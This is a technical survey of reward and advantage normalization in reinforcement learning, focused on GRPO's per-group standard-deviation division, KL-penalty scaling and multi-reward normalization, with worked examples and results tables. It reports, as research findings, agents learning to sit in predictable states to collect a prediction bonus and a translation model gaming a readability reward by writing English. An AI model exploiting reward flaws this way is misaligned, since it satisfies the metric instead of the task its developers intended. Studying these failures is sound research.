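Many pipelines also whiten the advantages. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL, Hugging Face's open training library, does this in its PPO implementation. If the reward includes the KL penalty, whitening divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so their relative weight doesn't change. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, whitening rescales only the reward, and the effective KL coefficient becomes beta times the standard deviation of the advantages.

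A second normalization can therefore undo the first. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes training with another open library, OpenRLHF. To make rewards comparable, the researchers normalized each reward model's scores with a mean and standard deviation measured once on the initial model's responses. They then normalized the advantages using each batch's statistics. With a separate KL term, the fixed divisor would cancel in the second step, because it scales the advantages and their standard deviation equally. It would still set the KL penalty's strength if the penalty were part of the reward. GRPO's group normalization uses a different divisor for each prompt rather than each batch.

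### Fixed scores for unfinished answers

Developers sometimes replace the reward model's score with a fixed number when a response breaks a formatting rule. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of -1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens. They had normalized the reward model, so -1 was one standard deviation below the reference model's average score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of responses would score below -1, and breaking the rule would raise their reward.

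Huang and colleagues also gave a reward of -1 to summaries without the token that marks the end of a text. Their reward model had learned to score responses only at that token, so its score for an unfinished summary had no clear meaning. They had centered the rewards but not rescaled them. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.91, a score of -1 is about half a standard deviation below average, and 30% of normally distributed scores would be lower. In one of their examples, the largest reward model gave -3.42 to a finished summary written by a model before reinforcement learning, so leaving that summary unfinished would have raised its reward by 2.42 points.

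The strength of such a penalty depends on the scale and shift of the other scores. If the scores change from R to cR + b, the fixed score has to change from -1 to -c + b to keep the same effect. The penalty also grows as the policy improves. If the average score rises from 0 to 3, an unfinished answer goes from 1 point below average to 4 points below. If the code subtracts a running mean before inserting the -1, the gap stays at 1. A developer could avoid choosing a number in advance by scoring unfinished answers one standard deviation below the lowest score in the batch, so that the penalty scales and shifts with the other scores.

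### Clipping and squashing

DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari video games, clipped every reward to the range from -1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1, the same as a 10-point reward. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping makes the agent maximize how often it scores instead of how many points it earns.

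Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues say in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Clipping still works well on Atari overall, because scoring frequently is a good strategy in many of the games. It also does not remove the dependence on scale. Clipping leaves rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 unchanged, but turns both into 1 if they are multiplied by ten.

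Squashing rewards with a logarithm makes the agent risk-averse, as logarithmic utility does. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 9 or an even chance of 0 or 30. The gamble has the higher average, 15. After squashing with ln(1 + r), the sure reward is ln 10, or 2.30, and the gamble averages half of ln 31, or 1.72, so the agent takes the sure reward.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses a logarithm without squashing the reward itself. Its agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. Some of its networks predict the logarithm of a quantity, and the program converts the prediction back. This works for predictable quantities, but for the gamble, a network trained with squared error would predict 1.72, which converts back to 4.6 instead of the average, 15. For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore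 estimates a probability for each of many possible values and uses those probabilities to average the values themselves, which can recover the 15.

### One configuration for many tasks

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train agents on many games without clipping rewards. Their method, PopArt, normalizes the value network's targets using a running mean and standard deviation. Updating these statistics would normally change all the network's predictions, so PopArt adjusts the last layer to compensate. For example, if the standard deviation doubles, PopArt halves the last layer's weights to keep the predictions the same in original units.

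PopArt therefore does not change the objective of an agent that picks the action with the highest value. For an agent with an entropy bonus, the effect depends on whether the policy update uses normalized values. If it does, the effective temperature drifts as it would with a running divisor. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) still used an automatic search to tune the entropy coefficient.

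*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on Catch, a simple game, using A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value network together. The test covered three reward scales, with 12 runs each.

| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt corrected the failure at the largest reward scale but not at the smallest, where both agents scored about as well as random play. A2C usually includes an entropy bonus, which could outweigh such small rewards if its size is fixed. Small updates could also explain the result.

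Schaul and colleagues divide the value network's prediction errors, leaving the rewards and values in their original units. The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Their divisor, sigma, comes from

sigma² = Var(R) + Var(gamma) × E[G²],

where G is the return. Gamma varies because they set it to 0 on the last step of an episode. Dividing an error by sigma does not change the prediction at which the average error is zero. The method therefore changes how fast the values are learned but not what they should be. Schaul and colleagues note that this matters when the values feed into a softmax policy with a set temperature. They did not test the method with an entropy bonus.

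On 57 Atari games, with one run per game, the scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single set of value estimates. The paper attributes this mainly to the Adam optimizer, which already compensates for differences in scale. The scaling helped a lot when one network learned ten sets of value estimates, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards.

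An extreme reward can destabilize PopArt's running statistics. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at 1,000,000, so the agent receives a reward of -1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped in response, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Performance remained stable with return-based scaling, which uses statistics from all the agent's past data.

DreamerV3 deals with the entropy bonus directly. Hafner and colleagues wanted to use the same temperature, 0.0003, for every task. They estimate the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smooth it with a running average, and divide the returns by S or 1, whichever is larger. In original units, the effective temperature is

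0.0003 × max(1, S).

If returns span 1,000 points, this is 0.3. Percentiles keep a few extreme returns from dominating the range.

Before an agent finds any reward, its estimated returns differ only through small errors, and the lower limit of 1 prevents the method from amplifying them. Without the limit, errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 would be divided by 0.001. This would make them a thousand times larger relative to the entropy bonus, and the agent would act on them instead of exploring. With the limit, however, reward scale has no effect only when S is above 1. If multiplying the rewards by 10 raises S from 0.05 to 0.5, the entropy bonus counts for a tenth as much as before.

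Hafner and colleagues also considered adjusting the temperature to reach a target entropy, as soft actor-critic does. They report that this slows exploration when rewards are rare and lowers final performance when rewards are frequent. With its fixed temperature, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks. On a benchmark that includes tests of robustness to reward scale, its largest improvements over earlier algorithms were in those tests. When the researchers removed its techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, return normalization was among the most important. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a later agent based on DreamerV3, keeps both the percentile range and the fixed temperature.

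In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these techniques also help PPO on 57 Atari games, whose maximum scores range from 10 to 89 million, and 35 simulated control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000. They did three runs per setting for Atari and five for the control tasks, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors in total.

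With reward clipping, PPO performed about equally well on Atari with and without the techniques. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO had with clipping. Predicting the logarithm of the return helped the most by far. Percentile scaling helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. On the control tasks, where returns were already in a moderate range, the full set of techniques made PPO worse.

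The small effect of percentile scaling is weak evidence of how useful it is with a fixed entropy bonus. PPO already divides advantages by their standard deviation, and Sullivan and colleagues found that percentile scaling worked best when that step was kept. If PPO's division comes after percentile scaling, it cancels any divisor that the whole batch shares, so the entropy coefficient of 0.01 has the same strength relative to the advantages with or without percentile scaling.

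## Dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO

GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i - m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every response has the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

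Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the wrong answers have an advantage of -0.58 each and the right one 1.73. Replacing every reward r with cr + b turns the mean into cm + b and the standard deviation into cs, which gives

(c r_i + b - c m - b) / (c s) = (r_i - m) / s.

Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5.01 therefore produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. c and b can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own m and s. A fixed or running divisor removes only a scale that all prompts share.

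Unlike the quantile methods, GRPO still uses the relative sizes of the gaps between scores in a group. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give different advantages from scores of 0, 1 and 1,000. The exception is a group of two, where the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets -1.

### The KL penalty is not divided

The original GRPO objective subtracts beta times an estimate of the KL divergence, and it does not divide this estimate by s. In a large group, the reward part of the objective for a policy pi is

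(average reward under pi - average reward under the sampling policy) / sigma,

where sigma is the standard deviation of this prompt's rewards under the policy that produced the samples. As with other divisors applied only to the reward, the penalty's strength becomes beta × sigma, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call the effective regularization constant.

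If the rewards grow tenfold, sigma does too, and the penalty's weight relative to the reward stays the same. But sigma also differs between prompts, and it shrinks as the policy concentrates on one response. This is the same feedback loop as with the running divisor, but within each prompt.

Since sigma moves with the policy, there is no fixed objective to maximize. Vojnovic and Yun look instead for stationary policies. If a stationary policy generates the samples, the best new policy is the same one. In the large-group limit, such a policy satisfies

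pi(y) × [1 - (r(y) - m) / (beta × sigma)] = pi_ref(y),

with m and sigma now calculated under pi itself. The bracket has to be positive for every response that the reference model can give, so no response can score more than beta standard deviations above the policy's average. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default beta of 0.04 in the TRL library. For the best response to be at most 0.04 standard deviations above average, the policy usually has to give top-scoring responses nearly all of the time.

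Solving for pi(y) gives beta × sigma × pi_ref(y) / (m + beta × sigma - r(y)). This has the same form as the optimum under a KL(pi_ref || pi) penalty, with beta × sigma in place of beta.

The reversed direction comes from the way the code differentiates its estimate. For a sampled response y, let u be pi_ref(y)/pi(y). The estimate is u - ln u - 1, and its average over the policy's own responses is KL(pi || pi_ref), as intended. But the code treats the samples as fixed when it differentiates, so it ignores how a change in pi affects which responses are sampled. The resulting derivative with respect to pi(y) is 1 - u. This is equivalent to the derivative of KL(pi_ref || pi), which is -u, because the extra 1 is the same for every response and has no effect when the probabilities must sum to 1. The derivative of KL(pi || pi_ref) is 1 - ln u.

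The two penalties act very differently on a response that training favors. Suppose the policy gives a response 10 times as often as the reference model does. The intended penalty's pressure against that response is 2.30, and the usual GRPO penalty's is 0.90. These values leave out the constant in the last formula, so that both pressures are zero when pi equals pi_ref. If the policy gives the response 1,000 times as often, the pressures are 6.91 and 0.999. The usual penalty's pressure can never exceed 1, before multiplying by beta.

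### A gap of a hundredth of a point

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and one earns a reward 0.01 higher than the other. The reference model gives the better answer with probability 0.1, and the KL coefficient beta is 0.04. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the better answer's odds by exp(0.01/0.04), or about 1.28, which raises its probability from 0.1 to about 0.125.

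In GRPO, let p be the better answer's probability. Its reward is (1 - p) × gap above the mean, and the standard deviation is gap × sqrt(p(1 - p)). The gap cancels, leaving an advantage of sqrt((1 - p)/p). The stationary equation becomes

p - sqrt(p(1 - p)) / beta = 0.1,

and its solution is p = 0.9987. The table gives the better answer's probability for three gaps. Its middle column keeps GRPO's usual penalty but leaves out the division.

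| Reward gap | KL(pi \|\| pi_ref), no division | Usual GRPO penalty, no division | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.661 | 0.999 |
| 1 | over 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

At the smallest gap, almost all of the difference comes from dividing by sigma, since changing the direction of the penalty only moves the probability from 0.125 to 0.128. Sigma is 0.003 under the reference model, so the effective coefficient starts at 0.00012 instead of 0.04. It falls to about 0.000014 by the time the policy settles.

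With groups of two, GRPO gives the better answer a probability of 0.964 regardless of the size of the gap. This matches the middle column's result for a gap of 1, because GRPO reduces every difference within a group of two to a win or a loss.

Correcting the direction of the KL penalty while still dividing by the standard deviation would make the outcome more extreme. Vojnovic and Yun find that with KL(pi || pi_ref), large groups and a small enough beta, the best policy always gives the better answer. Under the reversed penalty, the other answer keeps a probability of about 0.001.

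### Real differences and noise

A reward gap of 0.01 can be worth learning from. If the reward is the share of a program's tests that pass, the gap may mean that one program handles a case the other misses. A reward model may also compress its scores on some topics, and the division then restores differences that the scores understate. But GRPO gives the gap the same weight if it is only an error in the reward model.

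*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) formalizes this by modeling each reward as a true value plus noise. When the noise is large relative to the spread of true values, dividing by s magnifies tiny differences into advantages of around 1. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when a Bradley–Terry model supplied the rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

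*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore has a minimum squared error 2,500 times that of a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The effect can be severe when a small bonus is the only part of the reward that varies within a group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also predicted their next observation and earned a bonus equal to a coefficient, lambda, times any change in the prediction's accuracy. These bonuses mostly cancel over an episode, so at the usual lambda of 0.1 they could change the episode's total reward by at most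 0.1.

When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified them. Changing lambda, the bonus's weight, scales these differences and their standard deviation equally, so lambda cancels. Wang tested lambda values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in every case. Every run ended with a success rate of 0 or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly.

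| Training on ALFWorld, four-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with division | 49.5% |
| Bonus, with division | 1.0% |
| Bonus, no division | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division | 52.6% |
| Bonus, with division, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random bonus of the same variance, with division | 23.4% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The random bonus also did harm, but less, because an agent cannot learn to earn it. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the averages have a standard error of about 3.4 points. This error is far too small to account for the collapse, but it could account for the differences among the three rates near 50%.

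The division can also change the outcome when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to choose among four options of different quality, with a bonus for differing from the other responses. In groups of four, the trained model chose the best option with probability 0.878 without the division and 0.695 with it. In groups of eight, the probabilities were 0.797 and 0.717.

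More variety did not mean better results on a second task, where the goal was to match the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. With groups of four, the squared error was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it. Neither task used a KL penalty.

### The objective behind right-or-wrong rewards

For rewards of 0 and 1, the division has an effect even without a penalty. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. The standard deviation of the reward is sqrt(p(1 - p)). Subtracting the mean does not change the expected gradient, which is the gradient of p. After the division, the expected gradient in a large group is

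(gradient of p) / sqrt(p(1 - p)).

Dividing the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by the standard deviation sqrt(p(1 - p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)), because the derivative of 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)) with respect to p is 1/sqrt(p(1 - p)). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)) over prompts, not the average success rate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the normalization is part of the objective and not just a numerical convenience.

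On a single prompt, both objectives are highest when p is 1. They can disagree when a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. Suppose one update raises the success rate on a medium problem from 50% to 70%, and another raises it on a hard problem from 1% to 11%. The first update is better by average success rate (a gain of 0.20 against 0.10), but the second is better by the arcsine objective (0.48 against 0.41). Under the arcsine objective, an improvement from 89% to 99% on an easy problem would also gain 0.48, since the formula treats success and failure symmetrically.

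The arcsine objective gives a small increase in p a weight of 2 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Pass@k training also gives hard problems more weight, but it reduces the weight of easy ones, as Matrenok and colleagues showed.

Even with these weights, GRPO does not necessarily make its largest updates on extreme problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update for a group equals s times the difference between the average gradient directions of its correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, it equals s² times the same difference. In a group of eight, s is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.50 with four. With the division, the factor for one correct answer is therefore 66% of the factor for four, and without the division it is 44%.

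Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the total gradient from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. It lowers the share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%.

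Real groups are much smaller than the large-group formula assumes, and a group gives no update if its answers are all right or all wrong. For a group of G answers with success rate p, the probability of this is p^G + (1 - p)^G, which is 66% for a group of eight at a success rate of 5%. Averaged over Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would give no update. In a simulation with groups of eight, the most extreme problems received 17.0% of the gradient with the division and 14.3% without it, a much smaller shift than the formula implies.

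The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own adjustable success rate and trained them for 150 steps. The hardest quarter ended with an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may come from larger steps, because s never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The problems shared no parameters, so the simulation could not show what happens when progress on one hinders progress on another.

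### The KL term inside the reward

A developer could instead subtract the penalty from each reward before normalizing:

r_i - beta × ln[pi(y_i)/pi_ref(y_i)].

The exchange rate then stays at beta, as it does with a running divisor. With the two answers above, training would settle where both have the same penalized reward. This is the ordinary exponential tilt, which gives the better answer a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.999. Training is no longer invariant to reward scale, because multiplying the task reward by ten does not multiply the whole normalized quantity by ten.

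If all eight answers in a group are wrong, only the penalty varies between their rewards, so dividing by s cancels beta, just as it cancelled lambda in Wang's experiment. A beta of 0.001 then pushes the policy toward the reference model as strongly as a beta of 0.1. If the penalty were in the loss instead, the group's advantages would all be zero and the penalty would act at its intended strength. Division also causes a problem near the optimum, where the penalized rewards become nearly equal, so s approaches zero and the updates stay large when they should shrink.

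Yao and colleagues prove that putting the penalty in the reward leads to a different objective from putting it in the loss whenever the function of p that training maximizes is curved, as the arcsine is. They report that training collapsed, as they had predicted, when the penalty was in the reward. *ARES* (2025) also argues for keeping the penalty in the loss, because subtracting it from the reward makes the advantages more variable.

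The usual loss term is also flawed because it penalizes each word only for its own probability, even though an early word affects which words follow and therefore how much divergence accumulates later. Yao and colleagues calculate the advantage from the task reward alone. For each word, they then sum the log-ratios from that word to the end of the response, multiply the sum by beta, and subtract the result from the word's weight. In their main large-model test on mathematics, this improved pass@16 and kept the policy closer to the reference model than the usual loss term did.

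### The dispute over the division

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by s. According to Bay and Yearick, it was introduced to address a "question-level difficulty bias", in which dividing by s gives very easy and very hard problems too much weight relative to medium ones. Dropping the division makes the average success rate the objective again. It also makes reward scale matter again, so any KL coefficient has to suit the size of the rewards.

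In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of an objective changes, and long steps are safer where it is low. They prove that, near the current policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times sqrt(p(1 - p)). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore takes longer steps on prompts where this bound is lower.

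Their convergence guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for training without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A problem solved 20% or 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the condition holds when most problems are solved less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof assumes a simplified model, exact gradients and one correct answer per problem. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts do not interfere, which was nearly true at the start of the researchers' training runs but less so by the end.

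They compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by a single value for the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 300 steps, training accuracy was higher with per-prompt division than without division, by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. Per-prompt division also did better than using a single divisor for the whole batch, so a larger average step is unlikely to explain the whole gain. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three versions finished within one standard deviation of each other over three runs.

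Ge and colleagues also tested a method that may satisfy both sides. It samples prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides each update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update follows the average success rate, while each step still adapts to the prompt's curvature. The method kept a small lead in the seven-billion-parameter test.

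*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for the division: it makes the best policy's distance from the starting model about the same on every prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, the weak-tilt formula gives a distance of about p(1 - p)/(2 beta²), where p is the starting model's success rate on the prompt. Standardizing the rewards under the starting model sets their variance to 1, so the distance becomes about 1/(2 beta²). With beta at 10, that is about 0.005 nats for every prompt. Without the division, it would be about 0.00125 nats for a problem with a 50% success rate and 0.00045 nats for one with a 10% success rate.

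This equality holds only under a strong penalty. At a beta of 0.04, the best policy for these standardized rewards is almost always correct on both problems. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then about ln(1/p), which is 0.69 nats on the medium problem and 2.30 nats on the hard one.

Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without the division. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

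| Task | Test questions | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 210 | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Physics | 80 | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Biology | 50 | 58.9% | 53.2% |
| Materials science | 94 | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 67.3% | 63.5% |
| Average | | 65.8% | 64.6% |

The average was 1.2 points higher with the division, but physics and materials science scores were higher without it, and most of the test sets are small. When the model instead gave its most common answer out of 16, the averages were almost equal, at 67.3% and 67.1%.

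The same researchers got a clearer result from a related comparison. They weighted each question's loss in self-distillation, a method in which the model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing feedback. Weights of sqrt(p(1 - p)), which match the size of GRPO's updates, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%. Weights of p(1 - p), which match training without the division, gave 71.3%. Both had the same average weight, so overall step size does not explain the difference.

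Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In a separate evaluation on 140 ALFWorld games, Wang's agent trained with neither the bonus nor the division succeeded 57.9% of the time, while three runs with the division averaged 44.1%. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) argues that dividing by each question's standard deviation is a problem because it gives advantages of the same size to a question already on target and one far from it. It reports training a vision model with one running standard deviation for all questions, but the difference in results was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

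Ge et al. and Liu et al. ran their GRPO comparisons without a KL penalty, so their results are evidence about step sizes and the weighting of problems, but not about the effective KL coefficient, beta × sigma.

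## Normalizing each reward before adding them

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. With GRPO, they usually add the rewards and then normalize the total within each group, dividing by the standard deviation of the totals.

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged, but multiplying only one of them by 10 does not. For two rewards, the variance behind the denominator is

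Var(R1 + R2) = Var(R1) + Var(R2) + 2 Cov(R1, R2).

With more rewards, the variance in the denominator is the sum of every reward's variance and twice the covariance of every pair, so the reward with the widest spread usually contributes most of it. The denominator is the same for all responses in a group, so it only sets the size of the update. The numerator determines which responses training favors, and it includes each reward in its raw units.

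In the following group of four, a reward model gives each response a score, and a format check adds 1 or 0.

| Response | Score | Format | Total | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1.21 | -0.34 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | -0.73 | -1.45 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

The two rewards have variances of 5 and 0.25 and a covariance of -0.5, so their total has a variance of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 2.06. When we add first, the advantages follow the reward model's ranking exactly, and D comes first despite its broken format. For the last column, we divide each reward's deviations by its own standard deviation (2.24 and 0.5) and then add. C now comes first, and A overtakes B, because correct format is worth about 4.5 points of score (2.24/0.5) instead of one.

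*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward and the advantage in a large group. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

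### MO-GRPO and GDPO

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately and uses the sum as the advantage, so rescaling or shifting any of the rewards doesn't change it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalizes the sums over the whole batch. This last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change how the rewards trade off against one another.

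The weights have to be applied after the first normalization, because normalization cancels any weights applied before it. *RVPO* (2026) points out that it removes the difference between a criterion worth 0.3 and one worth 1.

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a group of two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The better response earns one reward in the first case, so the totals are 0 and 1, and both rewards in the second, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of -0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n - 1. Dividing by n would give -1 and 1.) GDPO also gives -0.71 and 0.71 in the first case, but before the batch step it gives -1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

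Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also separates these two cases, giving the better response an advantage of 0.5 in one and 1 in the other. But Liu and colleagues report that in larger groups this change adds only a few distinct sets of advantages, while GDPO adds many more.

More distinct advantages are not always an improvement, however. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that adding the rewards before normalizing them makes any two responses with the same total indistinguishable, whereas normalizing each reward first can separate them. But if the developer wants the highest raw total, those responses are equally good and training should treat them alike, so the argument for separating them depends on the raw units being wrong.

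Adding first also works poorly when rewards conflict. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, note that negative covariance can shrink the shared denominator almost to zero, which magnifies noise. If one reward gives three responses 1, 1 and 0 and another gives them 0, 0 and 1.01, the totals are 1, 1 and 1.01, and GRPO turns the 0.01 difference into a full-sized advantage. Under GDPO with equal weights, the two normalized rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero.

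### Experiments on translation

Ichihara and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. A GPT model then compared the trained models' translations with the untrained model's. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | MO-GRPO |
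|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability at the cost of accuracy in all three models. The Llama model went as far as writing simple English instead of Japanese. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

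A better readability reward removed most of this difference. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Better balance also doesn't easily explain the Qwen result in the table, because MO-GRPO and GRPO without division ended with almost identical scores on both training rewards.

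On general instructions, the researchers combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The paper treats this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but a developer who cared more about quality than length would see it as a failure to learn.

### Experiments on tools, mathematics and code

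Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from -3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
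| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, the smaller model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues describe this as instability, but the difference in scale suggests a more specific cause. The division doesn't change how much a point of format counts relative to a point of correctness within a group, but it does change how much each group counts relative to the others. If four responses differ only in format, and two of them get it right, their rewards differ from the mean by 0.5. If two responses earn 3 for correctness and two earn -3, their rewards differ from the mean by 3. GRPO's division gives both groups advantages of 1 and -1, while without it the format group's advantages are a sixth as large as the correctness group's.

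The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and each was either 0 or 1. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard competition, before the slash and the share of responses over the token limit after it.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
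| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses within the limit. On the four easier benchmarks the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

On coding tasks, the seven-billion-parameter model earned rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct programs short. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors.

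Results from other groups are less clear. Chen and colleagues report that GDPO was about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average in visual question answering. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling, with smaller batches and a different evaluation. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 on new prompts and GDPO scored 0.474. With three, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO scored 0.397, though GRPO's scores varied widely between runs. With four, the methods were again almost equal.

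### CorrGRPO changes only the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the raw total in the numerator and replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation. In the paper's example of four responses and three rewards, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third is only weakly correlated with them but has a much wider spread. The third reward's variance makes up 91% of the sum inside GRPO's denominator. In CorrGRPO, each reward contributes 1 to that sum, plus its correlations with the others.

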